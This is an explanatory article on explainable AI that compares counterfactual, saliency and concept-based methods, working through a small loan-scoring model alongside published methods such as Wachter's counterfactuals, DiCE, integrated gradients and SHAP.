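# Counterfactual, Saliency and Concept-Based Explanations of AI Systems: Which Suits Which Question and Which Person

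## What can be explained about an AI system, and who asks

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that develops ways to explain what machine-learning systems do. These systems need explaining because a training procedure produces them by adjusting numerical weights, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit a body of data. Nobody writes the rules, so the finished model can be accurate without anyone knowing how it arrives at a given output.

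Lending is a standard example. A bank trains a model on the records of earlier borrowers, the model turns a new applicant's details into a score, and the bank refuses her a loan because the score is too low. She may want to know what would have changed the decision, or which facts about her weighed most. Someone at the bank may want to know what the model computed on the way from her details to the score.

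Each of these questions roughly matches one of three families of method. A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a higher income. A saliency explanation, also called a feature attribution, scores how much each input feature, pixel or word mattered to the output. A concept-based explanation describes the model's behaviour in terms of properties that people recognise, such as stripes in a photograph, and that researchers locate in the model's internal activity.

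### A loan model small enough to work by hand

Let x₁ be an applicant's income and x₂ her debt, both in thousands of pounds. The model first computes two intermediate quantities, which in a neural network would be "hidden units":

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 20)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 10)

It then combines them into a score, s = h₁ − h₂ − 5, and the lender grants the loan if s is at least 0. The operation max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with zero, and real networks use it widely.

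Here the formulas give the hidden units a plain meaning. The first unit computes spare income, the amount by which income exceeds debt plus 20. The second computes heavy debt, the part of the debt above 10. The units in a trained network don't come with such labels, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to, and it may not be anything a person would name.

The applicant earns 40 and owes 15. Her h₁ is 40 − 15 − 20 = 5, and her h₂ is 15 − 10 = 5. Her score is 5 − 5 − 5 = −5, so the lender refuses the loan.

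### Target and access

The *input-output relation* of a model pairs each possible input with its output, regardless of how the model computes it. For the toy model, it lists every possible combination of income and debt with its score. The *internal states* are the values the model computes along the way, here h₁ and h₂.

A second lender shows how far apart the two can be. Its model has a unit for shortfall, g₁ = max(0, x₂ + 20 − x₁), instead of one for spare income. It keeps h₂ and computes the score as s = x₁ − x₂ − 25 + g₁ − h₂, which equals the first lender's score for every income and debt. For the applicant it is 40 − 15 − 25 + 0 − 5, again −5. Customers could not tell the two lenders apart by their decisions, even though for this applicant the first model computes spare income of 5 and the second computes a shortfall of 0.

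That difference matters a good deal in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be true of a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's own activations, layer by layer. The second lender's formula, offered as an explanation of the first lender's model, would pass the behavioural test perfectly but fail the explanatory one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the stricter standard because they think the reason for a prediction lies in the mechanism that produced it. They acknowledge that their programme rests on a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that well-generalising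 networks learn.

An explanation's *target* is the aspect of the system it explains. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) calls this the topic. Separately, *access* is what a method needs from the system to run. Some methods need only outputs, while others need gradients or activations.

The two are easy to confuse, usually because of gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. For the refused applicant, another thousand pounds of income raises the score by 1. Software normally computes this number by working backwards through the hidden units, so it needs access to the model's internals. But the number is the same for both lenders' models, even though the rise passes through h₁ in the first and along the direct link from income to score in the second, where g₁ stays at 0.

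This holds in general because, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the chain rule of calculus gives the same gradient whether one computes it through an intermediate function or directly. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs agree on all inputs, and they require every attribution method to give such networks identical attributions. They call this requirement implementation invariance and justify it by defining attribution as assigning credit for an output to the input features, which does not depend on how the network is built. So although computing a gradient with respect to the inputs requires access to a model's internals, the gradient describes only the model's input-output behaviour. *DD-CAM* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, concludes that methods of this kind do not indicate which internal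 representations drive a prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that two saliency methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, can give different scores to functionally equivalent networks. Both methods work backwards through a network and replace gradients with differences over larger steps. Sundararajan and colleagues count the differing scores as a defect, which they are, given what they want to explain. Someone who wanted to explain the internal states might be less bothered, although scores for input features would still be an odd way to report on hidden units.

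The same access can also be used to study a model's internal states. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for large language models, notes that one can take gradients with respect to inputs, activations or parameters. The gradient of s with respect to h₁ describes the internal states of the first lender's model, but it can't be computed for the second lender's model, which has no h₁.

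Published classifications often sort explanation methods by the access they need, but leave readers to assume that they sort by target. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, class saliency maps that draw on a network's inner states as "transparency-based" and put the maps of LIME, a method that needs only outputs, in another class, while warning that the two kinds of map look alike. An engineer needs that distinction to decide what to connect to what, but it does not establish what either map explains. *Position* (2026), a paper that recasts explainable AI as a causal problem, lists "how does the model transform inputs into outputs?" and "how do the model's internal mechanisms function?" as separate questions, but then says that feature attribution helps uncover the pathways inside the model. The two lenders are a counterexample for any method that satisfies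 implementation invariance, because their pathways differ but the method must give them the same attributions.

### Why this rather than that

Philosophers of explanation have argued that a question such as "Why did the bank refuse the loan?" is usually incomplete. According to Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and a cause that explains an event against one alternative may fail to explain it against another. In his example, a drought and a failure to build up food reserves both cause a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why it struck India rather than other countries.

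Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that applies this work to AI, uses Lipton's terms *fact* (P) for what happened and *foil* (Q) for the alternative that did not. He warns that some authors use "counterfactual" to mean the foil. The foil is an outcome that did not occur, such as a granted loan, whereas a counterfactual in the causal sense concerns a cause, such as an income that the applicant does not have. A counterfactual explanation links the two by giving a change of input and the different output that would have followed.

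Miller also cites a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who separate contrasts within one object, between two objects, and within one object over time. The applicant could be asking why the bank refused her rather than granting the loan, why it refused her but lent to her neighbour, or why it refused her now when it lent to her last year.

In the toy model, the explanation for the same refusal changes with the foil. Suppose one neighbour earns 40 and owes 10. His h₁ is 10, his h₂ is 0, and his score is 5, so he gets the loan. He and the applicant have the same income, so her larger debt explains why the bank treated them differently. Another neighbour earns 50 and owes 15. Her h₁ is 15, her h₂ is 5, and her score is also 5, so she gets the loan too. She and the applicant have the same debt, so the applicant's lower income explains the difference.

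Lipton's account fits these cases. On his view, we explain a contrast by citing a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. One of the open problems he lists is what to do when several differences pull in opposite directions. A third neighbour, who earns 60 and owes 20, presents that problem. She too scores 5, but she has more income than the applicant, which helped her, and more debt, which counted against her.

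The wording of a question may not make the alternatives obvious. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) asks why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was handing the apple back to Eve, but a bad one if the alternative was eating some other fruit in the garden. He calls the set of alternatives the contrast-class and argues that context supplies it.

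Context also determines which kinds of factors count as relevant. Van Fraassen borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson in which four people explain the same road death. The physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and the town planner the tall shrubbery at the bend. Van Fraassen argues that these answers cannot be added together into a complete explanation, because the planner holds the state of the brakes fixed and imagines different shrubbery, while the carriage-builder does the reverse, and nobody can do both at once. Similarly, an applicant who is refused a loan takes the model as given and imagines different finances, while a developer may take the applicant's finances as given and imagine different model weights.

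Miller reads the research as showing that people request only contrastive explanations, but he reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, usually because they are curious how it fits into the world, and that a good answer then traces an unbroken causal chain. A question about what the model computed on the way to its score can be of this kind, but it can also be contrastive, as when someone asks why h₁ was 5 rather than 15.

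People seldom state the foil, the alternative they are comparing the outcome with, and this is the more immediate problem for anyone building explanation software. Miller suggests that a system may have to ask the person for the foil or infer it. If a lender can only grant or refuse a loan, the alternative outcome is easy to identify, but the applicant may be asking why she was refused when her neighbour was not. Guessing the foil is much harder for an image classifier with a thousand labels.

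### Who asks

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that the useful question is to whom a system is interpretable, and they sort people into six roles. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, and data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training the system. Examiners audit or investigate it.

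Each role has its own aims. Creators want to understand the system well enough to improve it. Operators want to be sure they are giving it the right inputs or asking it the right question, and executors want to make good decisions. Decision-subjects want to know why a decision was made, perhaps out of curiosity, or perhaps to challenge it or get a different one. These aims can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a loan applicant may want to learn how to lower her risk score, while the lender may worry that she will game the system if she understands it too well.

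Plainer names will do for most purposes.

| Name | Role in Tomsett and colleagues | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-subject | Decision-subject | The applicant |
| User | Operator or executor | Staff who deal with applicants; senior staff who set the lending rules |
| Domain expert | No role of its own | An experienced credit analyst |
| Developer | Creator | The lender's engineers, or an outside firm's |
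| Auditor | Examiner | The financial regulator or ombudsman |

The table has no row for data-subjects because they don't see the system's outputs unless they also operate it, and because they are concerned with what happens to their data, which none of the three families of explanation addresses.

Including the domain expert in a list of roles needs some justification, because the term describes what a person knows, while the other roles describe a person's position. In the medical example that Tomsett and colleagues give, doctors operate the system, act on its advice and may have helped to build it. Unlike other users, they can compare an explanation with what they already know about the disease. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises lists of roles for failing to separate knowledge from position. Developers, for instance, want detail about single cases and single features, but this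 need not come from their expertise in machine learning, since an auditor with much less of it might want the same detail.

Preece and colleagues use broader groups and count decision-subjects as users. In their example of an insurer, the employee at the screen, the company's director and the client who wants a policy are all users. That is too coarse for comparing explanations, because the employee must decide whether to rely on a score, while the client may want to overturn a decision already made.

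These roles sometimes overlap or can be hard to assign. A driver following a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject at once, and Tomsett and colleagues report debating whether the executor of a treatment decision is the doctor or the patient. A person's role also does not determine what they want explained. Buchholz imagines a loan applicant interested in machine learning who asks both why her details led to a refusal and how the system works inside.

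## How counterfactual and contrastive explanations are computed

When a refused applicant asks what would have got her the loan, there are many true answers. In the toy model, the lender would have accepted her with the same debt of 15 and an income of at least 45, or with the same income of 40 and a debt of at most 12.5. Many combinations of changes to both would also have worked. A method for producing counterfactual explanations has to choose one or a few of these alternatives to show her, and most methods choose the one nearest to her actual case by some measure of distance.

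Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the formulation that many later methods extend. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted her at £45,000, with all her other details unchanged. This explanation describes only how the model's output depends on its input. They present this as an advantage because the applicant can use the explanation without understanding the model's internal logic.

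### The nearest input with a different output

Training adjusts a model's weights, whereas Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual record, x′ is the candidate counterfactual, f is the trained model and y′ is the desired score. The first term, the prediction term, grows as the candidate's score moves away from y′. The second is the distance between the candidate and the applicant's record. The number λ sets the weight of the prediction term relative to the distance. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, then repeatedly raise λ and solve again until the candidate's score is close enough to y′.

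For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the features and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of its spread. Suppose five earlier borrowers earned 20, 30, 40, 50 and 200. The median is 40, the gaps from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 160, and the median of those gaps is 10. The very rich borrower hardly affects this figure, though she would greatly inflate a standard deviation.

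In this example, the spread of income is 10, the spread of debt is 2, and the target score is 0, the lender's threshold. Near the applicant, both hidden units are active, and the score simplifies to s = x₁ − 2x₂ − 15. Her score is 5 points below the threshold. She can reach it by raising her income to 45, cutting her debt to 12.5, or combining smaller changes, such as earning 41 and owing 13. Which of these options is nearest depends on how distance is measured.

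| Distance | Earn 45, owe 15 | Earn 40, owe 12.5 | Earn 41, owe 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 5 | **2.5** | 3 |
| Sum of changes, each divided by its spread | **0.5** | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Sum of squared changes | 25 | 6.25 | **5** |

Each row gives a different counterfactual, and no other point that reaches the threshold is nearer by that row's distance. With the spread-weighted distance, the search raises income by 5 − 1/(20λ). The resulting income is 44.5 at λ = 0.1, 44.95 at λ = 1, and 44.995 at λ = 10. If λ is 0.01 or less, the search leaves the applicant unchanged and misses the target. As λ grows, the score approaches 0 from below, so a lender that applied its threshold strictly would have to set its target slightly above 0.

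All three counterfactuals are true of the model, so which one is given as the explanation depends on the metric. Dividing by the spread makes a change count as small if people in the data differ a lot in that respect, but this is a poor guide to how easy the change is for her. She may find it far easier to pay off 2,500 pounds than to earn another 5,000. Wachter and colleagues offer their distance only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task.

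The table also shows why the method adds up absolute changes rather than squared ones. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones, so it spreads the change over many features. Adding up absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, a property called sparsity, which makes the explanation easier to put into a sentence.

The choice of metric greatly changed the counterfactuals on a real dataset. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then computed counterfactuals that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unweighted squared distance, his counterfactual had an impossible grade-point average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Grade-point averages span only a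 few points, so even an impossible change counted as small. With the spread-weighted distance, his grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and his exam score rose to 34.9.

The same experiment exposed a racial bias. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search at first returned meaningless values such as 0.3. Once Wachter and colleagues restricted race to the two valid values, the counterfactuals for the Black students in their examples included being white, so the predictions for these students depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that a decision is independent of race, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

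Wachter and colleagues search with a standard gradient-based optimiser. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) lists several other methods, including genetic algorithms, searches through ever larger spheres around the applicant, and logical solvers that guarantee how close their answer is to the nearest counterfactual. A genetic algorithm can work from the model's outputs alone, while a logical solver needs a full description of the model. Both have the same objective, and the only part of the model it uses is the outputs. The two lenders in the previous section, whose models always agree on the score, therefore have the same nearest counterfactuals.

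### Several counterfactuals at once

A single counterfactual may be of no use to the person who receives it, for instance because it changes something she can't change. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore look for a set of k counterfactuals that differ from one another. Their method, DiCE, minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

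The c's are the counterfactuals, and the first two terms serve the same purposes as in Wachter's objective. The prediction term yloss is now a hinge loss, which falls to zero once an output clears the threshold by a fixed margin. A squared gap would keep pushing the output of a yes-or-no classifier towards complete certainty, which would result in larger changes than the applicant needs.

The last term rewards diversity. K is a table with an entry 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)) for every pair of counterfactuals. Its determinant, det(K), is zero when two of them coincide and grows as they move apart. For continuous features, DiCE computes dist by averaging the spread-weighted changes instead of adding them. The toy counterfactuals "earn 45, owe 15" and "earn 40, owe 12.5" are then 0.875 apart, so the determinant is 1 − (1/1.875)², or about 0.72. Pairing "earn 45" with "earn 46" would give a determinant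 of only about 0.09.

After the search, DiCE makes its results sparser by restoring slightly changed features to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the decision stays flipped. Users can also limit a feature's values or specify which features may change.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about incomes, loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all the examples it returned were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten, whereas methods without a diversity term produced more duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. To be varied, DiCE's sets had to include some examples further from the original input. The researchers also trained a very simple classifier on a handful of counterfactuals, to stand in for a person guessing how the model treats similar cases. In most configurations it identified cases with the desired outcome better than LIME, which fits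 a simple linear model around the input. No people took part, so the result concerns only how much information the examples carry, not whether readers can extract it.

The loan example from Mothilal and colleagues shows that a valid and diverse set of counterfactuals can still give poor advice. The model predicts that a borrower with an income of $69,996 and a loan grade of D will default. All four counterfactuals raise the grade to A or B, but the lending company assigns the grade. Two of the four lower the borrower's income, and one shortens a credit history of 26 years to 23. They found a similar problem in the income data, where more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed someone's education were infeasible. Most of these added a degree without increasing the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such cases afterwards with user-supplied rules, but say that building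 the rules into the search would be more efficient.

DiCE is still a common reference point. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026), for example, restates DiCE's objective as the standard way to obtain a varied set of counterfactuals.

### Plausible inputs

A counterfactual can also fail by describing something that could not exist. This danger is greatest with images. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier give it an entirely different label. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for these *adversarial perturbations* is the same as searching for a nearest counterfactual. The altered pictures seem to lie just outside the space of real images. We could truthfully tell someone that the network would have labelled a picture differently if a thousand pixels had been imperceptibly brighter,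 but she would learn nothing about objects from it.

Many methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, such as requiring the counterfactual to lie where the data are dense. Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausibility, which is whether an input could be real, from feasibility, which is whether the person could make the change. For example, a counterfactual that gives the applicant a better credit score is plausible, since there may well be someone otherwise just like her with that score, but it isn't feasible because she can't change her score directly.

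### What is present and what is absent

The method in *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) includes a plausibility term and splits a contrastive explanation into two parts. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself for the model to give the same output. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal absent feature that would have changed the output if it had been present. The terms come from medicine and criminology. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills suggests flu. In one of the paper's images, a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the 3 into a 5.

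To find a pertinent negative, the method looks for an addition δ to the input x that minimises

c · f_neg(x, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first term is low when the network scores some other class above the original one by a chosen margin. The next two keep the addition sparse and small. AE is an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress and rebuild real examples. It rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so the last term penalises additions that make the picture look unlike the training data. The constants c, β and γ weight the terms. For the pertinent positive, the method searches for a part of x that the network still assigns to the original class when given that part alone.

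In *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) show that finding a pertinent negative reduces to finding a counterfactual x′ = x + δ, with the sum of absolute changes as the distance. They allow any change to the input, whereas the original definition by Dhurandhar and colleagues allows only additions. Cutting the toy applicant's debt removes something from the input, so it would count as a pertinent negative only under Artelt and Hammer's definition.

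The two versions also treat the foil differently. The term f_neg is satisfied by whichever other class is easiest to reach, so someone who asks why the network classified a digit as a 3 rather than an 8 may get an explanation of why it wasn't a 5. Artelt and Hammer's formulation takes the alternative class as an input, so the person can specify 8.

Pertinent positives pose a further difficulty because the method needs a definition of when a feature is absent. Zero is a natural choice for a black pixel in a drawing of a digit, but an income of zero is still information about income. In the toy model, someone with no income and no debt scores −5 and gets no loan, so if absence means zero, nothing about the applicant needs to be present for the refusal. Artelt and Hammer recognise this case and suggest giving only the pertinent negative, or fixing some features in advance. They also allow baselines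 other than zero, but the explanation then depends on the choice of baseline, as counterfactuals depend on the choice of metric. If the baseline is the neighbour who earns 40 and owes 10, the pertinent positive is the applicant's debt of 15. If it is the neighbour who earns 50 and owes 15, the pertinent positive is the applicant's income of 40.

Artelt and Hammer compute pertinent positives in two steps. They first shrink as many features as possible to the baseline without changing the predicted class, then move the remaining features back towards their original values. For linear classifiers, both steps are linear programs, which standard software solves efficiently. The method of Dhurandhar and colleagues suits deep networks, but it has several constants to tune and offers no comparable guarantees.

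### Ranges instead of points

A counterfactual right on the threshold leaves no margin for error, so if the applicant aims for an income of 45 and reaches 44.9, the lender still refuses her. Interval counterfactuals give a lower and an upper bound for each feature, so that every combination of values within the bounds gets the desired output. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, credit the approach to Maragno and colleagues and compare it with single-point counterfactuals in an experiment with lay users.

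For the toy applicant, one such region is an income of 42 to 47 with a debt of 11 to 13.5. The score rises with income and falls with debt, so we only need to check the worst corner, an income of 42 with a debt of 13.5, where the score is exactly 0. The region gives her some room to miss a target. It leaves out many acceptable inputs, including the income of 45 with her present debt, because separate ranges for income and debt can't follow a slanted boundary.

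### When changing one feature changes others

All the methods so far can change one feature while holding the rest fixed, which people usually can't do. Karimi and colleagues describe a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, whose lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. She is $25,000 short, so the nearest counterfactuals raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000.

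Now suppose that people in her position save 30 per cent of their salary, so that the balance is X₂ = 0.3 · X₁ + U₂, where U₂ is everything else that affects it. Karimi and colleagues work out the effect of a raise in three steps taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Abduction* recovers the unobserved part from her record, U₂ = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. *Action* sets her salary to a new value, say $85,000. *Prediction* recomputes whatever depends on her salary, so her balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. Since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, a raise of $10,000 is enough.

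The method searches over actions instead of inputs for the one that produces the desired output with the least effort, once all its consequences are included. Such a route to a better decision is called *recourse*. She ends up at $85,000 and $28,000, which is further from her present record than the nearest counterfactual but takes about half the effort by the method's measure. Ignoring consequences can also make advice fail. If a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude, the temperature also falls, and the predicted yield may not improve.

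Karimi and colleagues compared advice taken straight from counterfactuals with advice based on a causal model, for 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had classed as bad risks. The counterfactual advice required on average 39 per cent more effort with one model and 65 per cent more with another. They prove that, if the causal model is right, the action requiring the least effort never requires more than one taken from a counterfactual, so the test shows only how large the saving is. That figure depends on trusting the causal model, which in this test consisted of linear equations they had fitted to the data.

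The weak point of computing counterfactuals with a causal model is that one has to trust the model. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that learning such a model from data requires assuming that no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, which can be unrealistic. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out, arguing that accurate ones are very hard to build and to explain to lay people. They also argue that one important use of a counterfactual is to let people check their records for mistakes. For that purpose it is right to treat the features as independent, because a clerk who mistypes a person's income does not change that person's bank balance.

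The disagreement is largely about what the explanation is for. An applicant who suspects an error in her file can use a counterfactual that changes only one number. If she wants to know what to do next year, she needs to know how changing one part of her finances would affect the others. Karimi and colleagues even suggest that existing methods should be called "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual", since they leave out the causal reasoning that "counterfactual" implies.

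### Counterfactual images

For images, an alternative to changing pixels directly is to make the change in a space where directions carry more meaning. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, use an *invertible* neural network, whose internal features contain enough information to rebuild the picture exactly. The network φ turns an image x into a list of features z = φ(x), and a linear classifier computes the score f(x) = w·z + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. To produce a counterfactual, they move the features along the weight vector and run the network backwards:

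x′ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw)

The new score is w·(z + αw) + b, which is the old score plus α(w·w), so the step size α determines how much the score changes. Suppose the weights w are (3, 4), the features z are (1, 2) and b is −16. The score is 3 + 8 − 16 = −5. Since w·w is 25, a step of α = 0.2 raises the score by 5, to 0. The features become (1.6, 2.8), and inverting the network shows what a picture with those features looks like. Repeating this with different values of α gives a series of pictures that runs from one class to the other.

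Moving along w is the shortest way to reach a given score in the feature space, measured by straight-line distance. This method still relies on a distance metric, but the network learns it, whereas Wachter and colleagues chose theirs by hand. Sixt and colleagues train the network to model the images as well as to classify them. They see the exact inverse as the main advantage over methods that attach a separate image generator, because the pictures then come from the same function that classifies them.

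The method needs access to the network's internal features, but the viewer sees only another picture and its score. Anyone could check that score without access to the features. The features do influence which picture appears. Two networks that gave every image the same score could arrange their features differently and so produce different counterfactuals for the same image. Each picture would be a true counterfactual for both networks, but neither picture would show the viewer how the features work.

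### Text and language models

Text poses a different problem because words are discrete, so changing a word in the direction a gradient indicates may not produce another word. An early method by Martens and Provost, which Wachter and colleagues discuss, removes words from a web page until a classifier no longer labels it "adult", but it cannot add words.

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, describes a more general tool called CFNOW, which converts text, images and tables into table-like features and searches in two stages. The first stage finds a change of any size that alters the classification, and the second reduces the distance from the original. If a classifier labels the restaurant review "the food was cold and the service slow" as negative, the first stage might delete "cold", "service" and "slow", and the second would put "service" back if the label stayed positive.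 The result is valid and fairly close to the original, but ungrammatical. A generative language model can help by proposing fluent rewordings, which the classifier then labels. The distance metric still has to be chosen, since replacing "cold" with "delicious" changes only one word but reverses the meaning.

The system being explained may be a language model. In *in-context learning*, the model labels a new case using labelled examples that a user puts in the prompt, with no change to its weights. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) addresses recourse in this setting and notes that DiCE and other classical methods assume a fixed trained model. With in-context learning, the decision rule depends partly on the examples, so changing them could change the decision for the same applicant. A statement that she would have got the loan with an income of 45 therefore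 holds only for a particular prompt. If the model writes free text instead of choosing a label, someone must also decide which outputs count as different before a search can begin, which amounts to specifying the foil.

Language models can also put counterfactuals into words. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) starts with a set of counterfactuals from DiCE, such as five alternative profiles for a person who a model predicts will earn less than $50,000, and has a language model explain them to that person. This may help, because a list of five profiles is hard to read. But unlike the profiles, the summary is not a direct output of the model being explained, so someone has to check it against them.

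## How saliency maps and concept-based explanations are computed

A saliency explanation leaves the applicant's record unchanged and scores how much each part of it mattered. Different definitions of "mattered" can produce different scores, and even opposite signs, for the same applicant and model.

### Gradients

The simplest definition is the gradient. For the applicant who earns 40 and owes 15, the gradient of the score is +1 for income and −2 for debt. Debt has the larger effect because each extra thousand owed both reduces her spare income and adds to her heavy debt. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an equivalent map for photographs, which shows how strongly the score for one class responds to each pixel.

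A gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Another applicant earns 20 and owes 5. For him, both of the network's hidden units are at zero and stay there if his income or debt changes slightly, so the gradient is 0 for both features. Yet income matters to his refusal, since he would get the loan if he earned 30. Sundararajan and colleagues say this violates an axiom they call sensitivity, which requires that if two inputs differ in only one feature and get different outputs, that feature has a non-zero score.

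### Integrated gradients and the hidden contrast

Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a second input called the baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

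Suppose the baseline is a person with no income and no debt. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the first applicant, income is 40α and debt is 15α. Heavy debt becomes positive once α passes 2/3, and spare income becomes positive once α passes 4/5. Income therefore has a gradient of 1 over the last fifth of the path and 0 before that, so its score is 40 × 1/5 = 8. Debt has a gradient of −1 through heavy debt over the last third of the path and another −1 through spare income over the last fifth, so its score is −15 × (1/3 + 1/5) = −8.

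The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline, a property called completeness. Here they add up to 0, because the person with no income and no debt also scores −5. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. That meaning is relative to the baseline, and other baselines give the same applicant very different scores.

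| Baseline | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 0, owes 0 (refused) | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| Earns 45, owes 15 (approved) | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Earns 40, owes 12.5 (approved) | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Earns 60, owes 20 (approved) | −20 | +10 | −10 |

The applicant's income of 40 counts in her favour in the first row and against her in the second. Both scores are correct, because the first compares her with someone who earns nothing and the second with someone who earns 45. The baseline determines this comparison, but a chart of the scores may not show it, so the contrast can stay hidden. The second and third baselines are two of the nearest counterfactuals from the previous section, so integrated gradients just identify the feature that each counterfactual changed. The baseline in the last row is the neighbour with more income and more debt, two differences that have opposite effects on the model's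 output. Integrated gradients assign a number to each difference but do not answer Lipton's question of which one to cite.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by implicitly comparing what happened with a case where the cause was absent. They recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and represents a complete absence of signal, such as a black image for an object classifier. In the toy model these two recommendations conflict. The person with no income and no debt comes closest to an absence of signal but scores −5, while the person who earns 45 and owes 15 scores exactly 0 but is an ordinary customer. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, even one on a penguin's back, because the method multiplies by the distance from the baseline.

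### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which compares an input with an average instead of a single baseline. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for this input and its average prediction.

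Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. With M features in all, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is the same as revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the expected output changes when feature i is revealed, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

We can use the two neighbours who got loans as the background. One earns 40 and owes 10, and the other earns 50 and owes 15. Both score 5, so the expected score is 5 before we know anything about the applicant. If we learn only that she earns 40, we combine that income with each neighbour's debt and get scores of 5 and −5, which average 0. If we learn only that she owes 15, we combine that debt with each neighbour's income and again get an average of 0. Once we know both, the score is −5. Each feature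 lowers the expected score by 5 in either order, so income and debt both have a SHAP value of −5. These values would be different if we used refused applicants as the background.

Combining her income with other people's debts assumes that income and debt are independent, which Lundberg and Lee offer as an optional simplification. Their definition uses conditional expectations, so the unknown debt should be typical of people who earn 40. The values then depend on how the features are related in the data as well as on how the model uses them.

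SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same baseline. If the only background case is the person with no income and no debt, the SHAP values are +12.5 for income and −12.5 for debt, instead of +8 and −8. SHAP runs the model on people who have the applicant's income but no debt, or her debt but no income, whereas the straight path of integrated gradients doesn't pass through these cases. Sundararajan and colleagues think such mixtures may be unlike anything in the training data and could distort the scores. But in another example where the two methods differ, they call preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective".

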